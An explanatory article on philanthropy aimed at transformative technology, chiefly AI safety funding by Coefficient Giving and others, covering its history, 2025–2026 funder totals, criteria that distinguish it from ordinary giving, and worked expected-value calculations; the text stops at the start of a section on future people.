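# Philanthropy aimed at transformative technology, and how it differs from ordinary giving

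## What this kind of giving is and where it came from

Transformative-technology philanthropy is charitable funding intended mainly to influence the development and effects of a technology that could remake society. The label is descriptive, since donors have no agreed name for this kind of giving. Most of the money goes to work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Donors usually justify a grant by its expected impact, reasoning that a small change in the odds of a very large outcome may be worth more than a certain but modest benefit.

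In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had existed only since June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving is a San Francisco grantmaker that draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Resolution researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The research should either bring higher-confidence alignment closer or produce evidence of why alignment is hard. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists the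 grant as its largest ever for AI safety. No one can yet name a person the money has helped. Its value depends on how soon very capable AI arrives, how badly things would go without the research, and how much difference the research makes.

### What the donors mean by their terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, the name under which Coefficient Giving worked until November 2025. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. (Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator out of which Open Philanthropy grew.) Under the rough definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed one, any of the following would qualify:

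- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

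Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Both definitions are based on AI's effects on the world. Two related terms are defined by ability instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences could be transformative while lacking many ordinary human abilities, but self-driving cars could spread everywhere and still not be transformative.

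In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the definition imagined a much smaller change, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences and in policy circles. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The chart only clarifies the definition, and Muehlhauser did not argue there that AI has a reasonable chance of causing such a change within decades, a claim he called "very contentious".

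Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If a project has probability *p* of achieving something worth *V*, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is *p* × *V*. A one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths therefore has the same expected death toll as one certain death. Karnofsky used that example in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post on AI risk, and said he would pay to avert such a risk if he had high confidence in the numbers. Donors in this field seldom have that confidence, because they have to estimate the probabilities without a series of past cases to count.

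An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists often care about existential risk because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, but a donor can care about it without being a longtermist. Nick Beckstead, replying to Karnofsky under the same 2010 post, calculated that cutting the risk by 1% would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive (1% of about seven billion). Adding future people makes the figure vastly larger. Even the smaller figure makes the cause look enormous, so the practical difficulty for a donor is judging whether any particular organisation can change the probability at all, which donors and charities were already arguing about in 2010.

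### From a small charity to a funding programme

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of these donors and the groups they support, begins with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI. In 2005 it began to work on the dangers instead, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence could do great harm to humanity, or even cause its extinction. A small group of private donors funded the early work, and the investor Peter Thiel became the lead donor. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study existential risks of all kinds. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research,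 and that critics held this against them.

Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he first encountered these ideas in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. GiveWell looked for charities that could show evidence of doing good, and its followers kept asking what it thought of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky answered briefly in a 2010 post. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

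Karnofsky explained his reasoning in the comments below the post. He agreed that a charity that reduced existential risk, even by a modest amount, could do more good than the best charities helping people today, but he rejected the quick step from there to the conclusion that the existing charities deserved the money. He had discussed many proposals and found none that he believed would improve the odds of survival by more than a negligible amount. It bothered him that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the proposals and the people behind them. He also thought that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were easier to hold to account and more likely to succeed. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he had changed his mind, he said he still endorsed every point in the post.

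The Institute relied on small sums at the time. In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, Louie (2011) appealed to readers of an online forum, one of whom replied that he had just given $1,850. The plans for 2012 included a new website, another annual conference, and a document "making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy". That document would put the Institute in direct competition with GiveWell's recommended charities, since GiveWell also tries to identify where a dollar does the most good.

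An interview with GiveWell hindered the Institute's appeal for money. One forum reader took it as a bad sign that the Institute had told GiveWell it had no immediate plans for new money. Louie objected that the interviewee ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the Institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that the Institute's president had arranged the meeting and that he and a colleague had corrected the notes before publication. The dispute was about whether an organisation can say what it would do with more money, which matters as much for a $160 million grant as for this modest appeal.

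Meanwhile, much larger donors were preparing to give. Tuna left journalism in 2011 to work full-time on giving away the fortune Moskovitz had made. Forbes India reports that she spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts and ignored the advice many of them gave her to fund causes she felt passionate about. She settled on three tests for a cause: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others spend) and tractability (how much additional money would achieve). According to GiveWell (2017), the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy, an independent organisation from June 2017.

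The first large AI safety grants came in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview of the field published that August, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. By then, according to Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, to pass on as research grants. Moskovitz and Tuna added $1 million. This brought the programme to $11 million, more than the two older institutes together would have spent in five years. Many established academics applied, which brought the subject to people outside the small group that had worked on it until then.

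Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He worried about misuse, such as authoritarians or terrorists obtaining very powerful tools, and about accidents, in which a capable and unchecked system pursues a badly specified goal. He expected AI to do good on the whole and did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make up for the low odds. That year, Open Philanthropy committed mainly senior staff time, because he was unsure of finding large grants to make. He promised a formal review after about a year.

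Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, but since 2010 he had come to see technical problems that researchers could usefully start on. He had also come to believe that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. He admitted that the evidence for that number was thin. He gave expert surveys little weight because he thought respondents answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three AI researchers who were also close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, though he warned that they were not a representative sample. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes a further change, in how much weight he gave metrics and "feedback loops" when judging whether an idea is promising. This bears directly on his earlier doubts about the existential risk charities, which rested partly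 on their lack of near-term, checkable results.

The programme then grew for almost a decade, and in 2017 the couple's foundation also put $30 million into OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Two name changes followed in the autumn of 2025. In October the AI programme, previously called "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", became "Navigating Transformative AI". Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that some people had mistaken the organisation for an opponent of AI or of technology in general, and that it wanted room to fund work on the best outcomes as well as the worst. Most of the money would still go to preventing catastrophes. The update gave three reasons for philanthropists to fund this work: markets neglect it because everyone benefits from safer technology whether or not they pay, competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety,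 and governments had been slow to respond.

In November the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. It presented the new name as a step towards serving many donors, and opened its programmes as funds that others could contribute to (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Other donors had contributed over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement.

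### Who gives, and how much, in late 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) offers the fullest public count of this money, with figures as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a funder and appears in its own table. It describes many of the figures as best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The ten funders below include Manifund and every funder it expects to give $20 million or more in 2026.

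| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Grants on two public lists for 2025; planned commitments for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | An estimate; no list of these grants public by 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to wealthy donors) | $60M | $200M | Money directed in 2025; for 2026, a target on a web page since taken down |
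| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | For 2026, an upper limit across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund, UK and Sweden) | no figure | $100M | Money it plans to "mobilize" by the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (organises grant rounds for large donors) | $35M | $64M | Annual total for 2025; expected payments from the main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons (new platform for several donors) | $0 | $45M | Expected from a first round with no published results |
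| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (pooled fund for urgent gaps) | about $15M | $40M | An estimate for 2025; private communications for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | Announced grants for 2025; an estimate for 2026 |
| Manifund (open funding platform) | $6M | $8M | Donations made; 2026 extrapolated from $7.05M by 1 November |

Coefficient's own post roughly supports the figure in its row. The organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, the total of everything on the public lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks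 more widely. Those lists also omit some grants, including the one to Resolution, so neither number is exact. The other rows are based only on Manifund's compilation.

Committed money may also be paid years later, or only if conditions are met. Part of Resolution's grant is conditional, and Coefficient has promised $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Much of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will presumably reach grantees in 2027 or later.

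The gap is far greater at the OpenAI Foundation. It pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" in October 2025, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported a plan to invest at least $1 billion during 2026. By late September 2026, the Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's guess at the AI safety part.

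The figure for 2025 is zero even though the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits that year. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 such groups, which work in community services, the arts and local journalism. These grants help organisations explore AI and use it if they wish. They do little to change how the technology turns out, and Manifund doesn't count them. The same is true of much other giving by people who made their money in technology. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan funding disease research that uses AI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and his wife donating computing capacity to scientists.

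The thirteen rows of Manifund's full table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, including double counting. Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 54%, but this drop overstates how far the sources of money have spread. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, long relied on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz funded $29 million of the $63 million in grants recommended in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz also donates to Lightcone Commons.

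The couple have still given more to global health, an ordinary cause, than to anything else, Forbes India reports. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, 2026), about as much as it expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year.

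## Criteria for telling it apart from ordinary philanthropy

Coefficient Giving funds both GiveWell and AI safety, and in each case it tries to estimate where money will do the most good. Knowing who the donor is, or even how the donor reasons, is not enough to tell the two kinds of giving apart. Donors and scholars have described seven features that might do so, though most of them were explaining their own work and did not offer a formal test:

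- The money acts on the technology and its effects, instead of using the technology to serve another cause.
- The donor picked the cause by comparing it with others, not because of a personal connection.
- The donor relies on expected value where other donors would want proof of past results.
- Most of the people who benefit live in the future, or nobody can identify them.
- Feedback is scarce, because the outcome comes once and late.
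- There is a deadline after which money may no longer matter.
- The grant has a real chance of doing harm.

Some of these criteria, such as what a grant funds and whom it is meant to benefit, describe the donor's aim. Comparing causes and relying on expected value are methods that a donor can use for any purpose. Scarce feedback, a deadline and the chance of harm are conditions of the work that result mostly from the aim.

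### AI as a tool and AI as a field

Campos and Schiff distinguish two ways AI matters to philanthropy. Charities can use it as a tool, for example to predict who will donate or to find out which programmes work. This category also includes "AI for good" projects, which use AI to help restore forests, read medical scans or translate government documents. Philanthropists can also work on AI itself, because it causes or worsens problems such as discrimination, surveillance, job losses and arms races.

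Much of the giving that mentions AI funds its use as a tool. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for open scientific datasets. One grantee will test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs small molecules, which could reduce the failure rate of new drugs. In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Both projects depend on advanced AI, but the donors want better medicines and better-run cities.

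The field is broader than AI safety. Campos and Schiff distinguish the people who work on extreme risks from a larger AI ethics movement that focuses on bias, transparency and power, though the two share concerns such as manipulation and job losses. In 2017, for instance, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into a fund for research on bias, accountability and the development of AI in the public interest, according to Observer. A grant to correct one biased hiring program involves AI but has little bearing on whether AI remakes society. The object criterion must therefore also require that the donor be trying to influence the technology's effects on society as a whole.

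Campos and Schiff define their own subject more narrowly, counting only those who try to reduce extreme risks. That definition would exclude a donor who expects AI to transform the economy and wants the gains to reach poor countries. The broader definition is better here because a technology can transform society without causing a catastrophe.

A rough check is whether the problem a gift addresses would remain if AI stopped advancing and the existing systems disappeared. Alzheimer's disease would remain, but the problem of aligning advanced AI would not. The check works less well for projects that prepare society for AI's effects. Observer reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $14 million towards a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments because he was interested in what happens to ordinary people if AI transforms the economy. The study followed 3,000 lower-income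 people in Texas and Illinois for three years, and about a third received $1,000 a month. Altman's motive concerned AI, but the study would have been just as useful to someone interested only in poverty.

### Who benefits

Karnofsky made the usual argument about beneficiaries in a December 2017 talk (GiveWell, 2018). He reasoned that an event that derailed civilisation could affect very large numbers of people in future generations, so a donor who plays a small part in preventing one also plays a small part in all those later lives. He mentioned nuclear war and climate change as familiar examples, and named pandemics and AI as the two biggest risks.

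Ordinary charity doesn't always help people whom the donor could, in principle, meet. Food banks and scholarships do, but the best-studied health charities do so only partly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that such charities can save a life for around $5,000. A bed-net charity can't know which children would have died without its nets, though it may know which households received them. Medical research is also partly for patients who have not yet been born.

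The criterion can also exclude giving that is aimed at transformative technology. Karnofsky told his audience that nobody knew when or whether AI capable of superhuman science would arrive, but that there was a decent chance of it within their lifetimes. If it does arrive that soon, many of the people whom AI safety grants might protect are alive today.

### How the donor chooses

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes philanthropists as usually choosing causes through personal experience. Someone who had an inspiring teacher funds education, and someone whose relative falls ill funds cancer research. Coefficient concedes that these donors might give much less, or nothing, without the personal connection, but it considers the choice of cause a philanthropist's most important decision. Open Philanthropy argued in 2012 that philanthropists seemed to ask the fewest critical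 questions about this choice.

The alternative is to compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. For example, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis, but cancer research receives about 100 times as much money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death. Since 2012 Coefficient has looked into hundreds of causes in this way, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. Its staff start with a quick review and interviews with experts. If a cause looks promising, they write a longer study and sometimes make a few exploratory grants before the organisation commits to a full programme.

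Comparing causes can lead donors far from their own inclinations. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's philanthropy centre, in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for most of her career her heart was in global health. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety but did not fully share their sense of urgency until she had watched the technology advance for years.

Comparing causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of giving. Coefficient also used the same process to choose lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year and previously attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding, but that work isn't transformative-technology philanthropy. A donor who funds alignment research because a friend works on it is still trying to change how AI turns out, even without comparing causes.

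In the same 2017 talk, Karnofsky contrasted GiveWell's standard of proof with that of hits-based giving. He said GiveWell checks a charity until it has a strong case that the programme will probably work or has high expected value. Hits-based giving, which he called "in some ways" the opposite philosophy, means trying many things, expecting a lot of them to fail dramatically, and hoping that a few successes will be big enough to justify the rest. Both approaches can use expected value, but GiveWell can base its estimates on studies of programmes that have already run, which AI safety donors cannot do.

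Medical donors often lack such proof too. Open Philanthropy once reviewed proposals that the US National Institutes of Health's high-risk programme had rejected, and funded some. Observer reports that Coefficient launched a $200 million fund in May 2026 to develop vaccines against Group A strep. Berger notes that the disease kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but receives around one-hundredth of the funding for vaccine research. The fund meets both criteria for method, since Coefficient compared causes and accepted that the research might fail, but its purpose, preventing a disease, is still that of ordinary philanthropy.

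### Feedback, deadlines and the chance of harm

Donors who try to prevent an AI catastrophe learn slowly, according to Campos and Schiff. An extinction is "unique and irreversible", so there are no past cases to learn from. If no catastrophe happens, it is still hard to tell which grants, if any, helped prevent it. Donors therefore rely on indirect signs, which they choose based on what they already believe about the source of the danger. Environmental donors can at least measure water quality or carbon emissions.

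Berger similarly contrasts bed nets, where a funder can learn and adjust quickly, with grants to guard against global catastrophes, where the possible gain has to make up for the lack of learning. He places policy advocacy and scientific research in between. So feedback is scarce in many causes, and how scarce it is varies within AI safety. Researchers can soon find out whether a method detects deception in a particular model, even if they can't find out whether it has made the world safer.

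Berger also writes that new funders have a "narrow window" in which to play a crucial role in fast-moving fields such as AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that speed is the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. He says societies took millennia to protect themselves from fire and decades to make electricity safe, but AI is changing within years.

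Ordinary causes can be just as urgent. Lead irreversibly damages children's brains, and Tuna regrets that Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but then waited for more research. Still, a donor who fails to help this year's children can help next year's. If transformative AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, money for that research may come too late for everyone. This deadline depends on a forecast, however, and a donor who expects slow progress could fund the same research without believing there is a deadline.

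AI safety work can do harm because it can also speed up AI. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, an important organisation in the field, closed one of its core programmes over serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm. Ordinary philanthropists do harm too. Palfrey (2025), in *Future Problem-Solving*, an essay by the president of the MacArthur Foundation, observes that the list of bad philanthropic practices is long and that large donors have backed policies that hurt communities. But a charity that hands out more bed nets than it planned does not make malaria worse. AI safety is unusual because a project can achieve its immediate aim, such as making AI more useful, and still bring closer the danger it was meant to prevent.

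### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five cases, one of which covers two programmes at the same foundation. The entries are judgements based on the donors' stated aims.

| Criterion | Bed-net charity | Rockefeller crop research | Nuclear-security grants | OpenAI Foundation: Alzheimer's | OpenAI Foundation: AI resilience | Gates Foundation and Anthropic: Claude programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
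| Acts on a technology that could remake society | No | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Cause chosen by comparison | Yes, for donors who follow GiveWell | Unclear | Depends on the donor | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Expected value in place of proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Future or unidentifiable beneficiaries | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Scarce feedback | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
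| Deadline for the whole cause | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Success could defeat the purpose | No | No | Possibly | No | Possibly | No |
| Classification | Ordinary | Ordinary, but close | Transformative technology | Ordinary | Mostly transformative technology | Ordinary |

The crop research is the hardest to classify. The Rockefeller Foundation funded work on improved crops that, in Karnofsky's account, led to the Green Revolution and lifted several countries out of deep poverty. Tuna points out that the work looked speculative at the time. Its effects were enormous but smaller than those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and the crops were a tool against hunger. Someone with a lower threshold for a "transformative" technology could reasonably include them.

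Nuclear-security grants qualify even though they have nothing to do with AI. Palfrey calls nuclear weapons a long-standing existential threat and thinks it worthwhile to fund independent researchers and "Track II" dialogues, in which people outside government talk when officials aren't. The donors want to change how a dangerous technology turns out, and if no war happens, they learn little about whether their grants helped. Campos and Schiff also liken the AI safety sector to the nuclear safety community because both are led more by elites than by a mass movement. Nuclear security lacks the deadline, since nuclear weapons have existed for eight decades and donors can still work to reduce the risk.

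The OpenAI Foundation's two programmes show why the donor's identity is a poor guide. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen described more than $100 million in planned grants to six research institutions. Scientists at one of them, the Arc Institute, will expose model brain tissue to different combinations of risk factors and use the results to train AI models, which will suggest further experiments. Other grantees will design drugs or look for signs of the disease in blood. The odds are poor, because companies and researchers have tested over 100 Alzheimer's drugs since 2000 and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen expects both setbacks and revisions to the approach as results come in. He was a managing director at Coefficient Giving before he joined the Foundation (Observer, 2026), so a similar tolerance of failure in a medical programme is unsurprising.

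Zaremba's programme was preparing more than $130 million in grants for defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Model safety is a clear case of acting on the technology. Defence against pandemics is mixed, because protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would also save lives in a natural outbreak. A grant for air cleaning counts as transformative-technology philanthropy if the donor is mainly worried that AI could help someone design a pathogen, but as ordinary public health if the worry is influenza.

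The Claude programme is a four-year, $200 million partnership between the Gates Foundation and the AI company Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that the foundation contributes grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic contributes staff support and credits for using its AI model, Claude. Anthropic says the largest part will go to health in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers will use Claude to look for vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases, starting with polio, HPV and dangerous pregnancy disorders. Other projects will tutor schoolchildren and help smallholder farmers.

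This programme seems closer to ordinary philanthropy. It does little to affect how AI develops or who controls it, and its partners can judge it by the usual measures of health, learning and income. Anthropic will also improve Claude's performance on farming questions and publish datasets and tests that other developers can use, but these changes serve the farmers and patients. The programme could still be counted as philanthropy aimed at transformative technology, because who benefits from AI is part of how the technology turns out.

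### The conventional foundations' view

MacArthur is a large conventional foundation that also funds work to influence AI. In an essay on the idea of an AI arms race, Palfrey argues that philanthropy works best when it values "prudence over speed" and collaboration over competition, and that rapid, reactive measures rarely bring meaningful change. MacArthur does almost none of its AI work alone, because a foundation could spend everything it has in a year and still fall short of what is needed. Before entering a field, it considers whether the problem is meaningful and whether philanthropy is well suited to help. Many causes could pass this test, and MacArthur doesn't need to rank them to apply it.

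Palfrey is most concerned with harms that people can already see. AI is disrupting livelihoods and concentrating power, he writes, and an unchecked race would make both worse. He proposes giving communities and civil society more influence over the technology. In February 2025 MacArthur joined governments, technology companies and other foundations in launching Current AI, a $400 million foundation for AI in the public interest. In *Future Problem-Solving*, Palfrey sets aside the existential questions, which he considers worthy of attention but well covered elsewhere.

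The preference for prudence conflicts with the haste of donors who expect transformative AI soon. Building a broad coalition usually takes longer than the six weeks Coefficient took to settle its grant to Resolution. Yet Palfrey also thinks time is limited. He writes that policymakers missed their chance in the 1990s to spread the benefits of the internet fairly, and that they now have a similar chance with AI.

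MacArthur's grants on AI governance are transformative-technology philanthropy by the object criterion. Palfrey thinks AI could become one of the most transformational technologies in history, and he wants foundations to help shape its direction. MacArthur shares this aim with Coefficient but uses a different method. The Group A strep fund uses Coefficient's method to pursue a different aim.

### Whether the difference is one of degree

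A sceptic could argue that all serious philanthropy looks ahead and takes risks, and that AI donors just do more of both. Palfrey's general account supports this. He describes philanthropy as "fundamentally about futurism" and separates it from charity, such as bringing clean water to people after a disaster. He argues that foundations should provide "patient capital" to change the course of history, and that if they don't, it would make more sense to tax the money and spend it on current needs.

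Berger once expected Coefficient's best grants to go to either well-proven programmes or long shots. He now thinks donors can make high-impact grants at any level of risk, including in policy work and scientific research. Tuna says Coefficient has no inherent preference for risky projects.

The objection succeeds against most of the criteria. Evidence can be stronger or weaker and feedback faster or slower, with no obvious point at which a grant changes from one kind into the other. The objection is much less convincing against the object criterion. Making an Alzheimer's trial riskier does not turn it into work on AI, and an alignment project with quick, measurable results would still be an attempt to change how AI turns out. The object criterion still leaves some questions of degree, such as how large a social change has to be, or how much of a mixed programme concerns the technology.

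The object of the grant is therefore the most useful criterion for telling the two kinds of philanthropy apart, provided that the donor is trying to influence society-wide effects. Whether a donor compares causes and relies on expected value helps distinguish donors like Coefficient from those like MacArthur within the field. Scarce feedback, deadlines and the chance of harm are common where donors fear a single catastrophe, but nuclear security has no clear deadline and some AI projects produce quick results. The type of beneficiary is the least useful criterion, because almost every case in the table benefits people who can't be named.

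## How the expected impact of a grant is calculated

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains expected value with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Coefficient considers them equally promising, because 10% of 5,000 is 500. Both grants cost $2,000 per expected death prevented.

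A grant meant to avert a catastrophe needs one more step. The catastrophe may never happen, whether or not the donor pays, so the donor has to estimate how far the grant changes the odds. The formula is:

*expected benefit per dollar = (change in probability × value at stake) ÷ cost*

The change in probability is the chance of the catastrophe without the grant minus the chance with it. The value at stake is whatever the catastrophe would destroy, which donors often count in lives.

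Percentages cause confusion here because they can be relative or absolute. If the risk is 5%, a relative cut of 1% lowers it to 4.95%, but an absolute cut of one percentage point lowers it to 4%, a reduction twenty times as large. Some writers measure absolute changes in basis points, a unit from finance equal to one hundredth of a percentage point.

### Counterfactual impact and diminishing returns

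A donor should count only what would not have happened without the grant. GiveWell (2021) does this for a $4,500 donation for bed nets in Guinea. The money buys about 1,001 nets. People use about 795 of them, which protect 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would normally die each year from any cause, and studies suggest that the nets prevent about 0.6 of those deaths a year. Since nets last 2.1 years on average, the donation prevents about 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowers the figure to 1.0, because it expects other funders to respond by moving some of their money from nets to other programmes.

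The adjustment for what would have happened without the grant can be large. GiveWell made its biggest grant to date, $276 million, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it thinks the grant added only 46 million to the nets people would have received anyway. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety laboratory. If another donor would have covered the laboratory's budget, the grant mostly frees that donor's money, and its impact depends on what that donor does with the money instead.

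The donor also needs the marginal value of the money, meaning the good done by the next dollar. This is usually lower than the average, because the earliest money tends to go to the best opportunities. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives an example of how large the drop can be. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90% of the asteroids near Earth's orbit that are at least a kilometre wide. Finding nearly all the remaining asteroids wider than ten kilometres would cost up to $1.2 billion more. By the paper's figures, a dollar spent on this remaining search would reduce the risk of extinction by roughly 1/1,700 as much as a dollar spent on the original survey. A donor who used the original survey's average to value the new search would therefore overestimate its benefit by a factor of roughly 1,700.

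### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented, except the world's population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a project that might help prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The second column of figures shows the result if the project is ten times less effective than the donor thought.

| Step | Main case | Ten times less effective |
|---|---|---|
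| Cost of the grant | $10 million | $10 million |
| Risk of the catastrophe without the grant | 5% | 5% |
| Relative cut in the risk | 1 part in 100,000 | 1 part in 1,000,000 |
| Absolute change in probability | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 100 million |
| Expected lives saved, out of 8.2 billion | 4,100 | 410 |
| Cost per expected life saved | about $2,400 | about $24,000 |

For comparison, GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation's nets from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. The grant costs less than half as much per life as the nets in the main case, but more than four times as much in the weaker case. It would match the nets' cost per life if it cut the risk by about one part in 225,000.

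No study could show whether a grant had cut the risk by one part in 100,000 or one part in a million, yet the choice between the grant and the nets depends on the answer. GiveWell's figure is uncertain too. GiveWell (2017) warns readers not to take its estimates literally, and says that in 2011 it found and corrected errors that had put a published estimate in a standard health reference work off by a factor of about 100. But GiveWell can find and correct such errors because it studies programmes that have already run.

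A donor who counted years of life rather than lives would favour nets somewhat more, because nets mainly save young children, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability as a formula

The three tests that donors use to compare causes can also produce a figure for good done per dollar. Coefficient Giving applies the same tests to individual grants, though usually as questions and not as a calculation. For the calculation, each test becomes a ratio:

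- **Importance:** good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability:** percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources ÷ dollars added

When a donor multiplies the three ratios, the percentages cancel and leave good done ÷ dollars added.

Suppose the field in the worked example already has $1 billion, another invented figure. Removing the whole 5% risk would save 410 million expected lives, so solving 1% of the problem would save 4.1 million. The $10 million grant adds 1% to the field's resources. If that increase solves one part in 100,000 of the problem, the grant saves 4,100 expected lives, as before.

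Now suppose the field has only $100 million. The same grant would add 10% to its resources, and with the same tractability it would save 41,000 expected lives. This is why donors look for neglected causes, and why the case for another grant weakens as other donors join. Manifund estimates that philanthropic funding for AI safety could more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If tractability stayed the same, a $10 million grant would achieve less than a third as much in the larger field. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

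### Adding future people

The worked example counts only people who are alive now. A donor who also counts later generations gets a very different answer.

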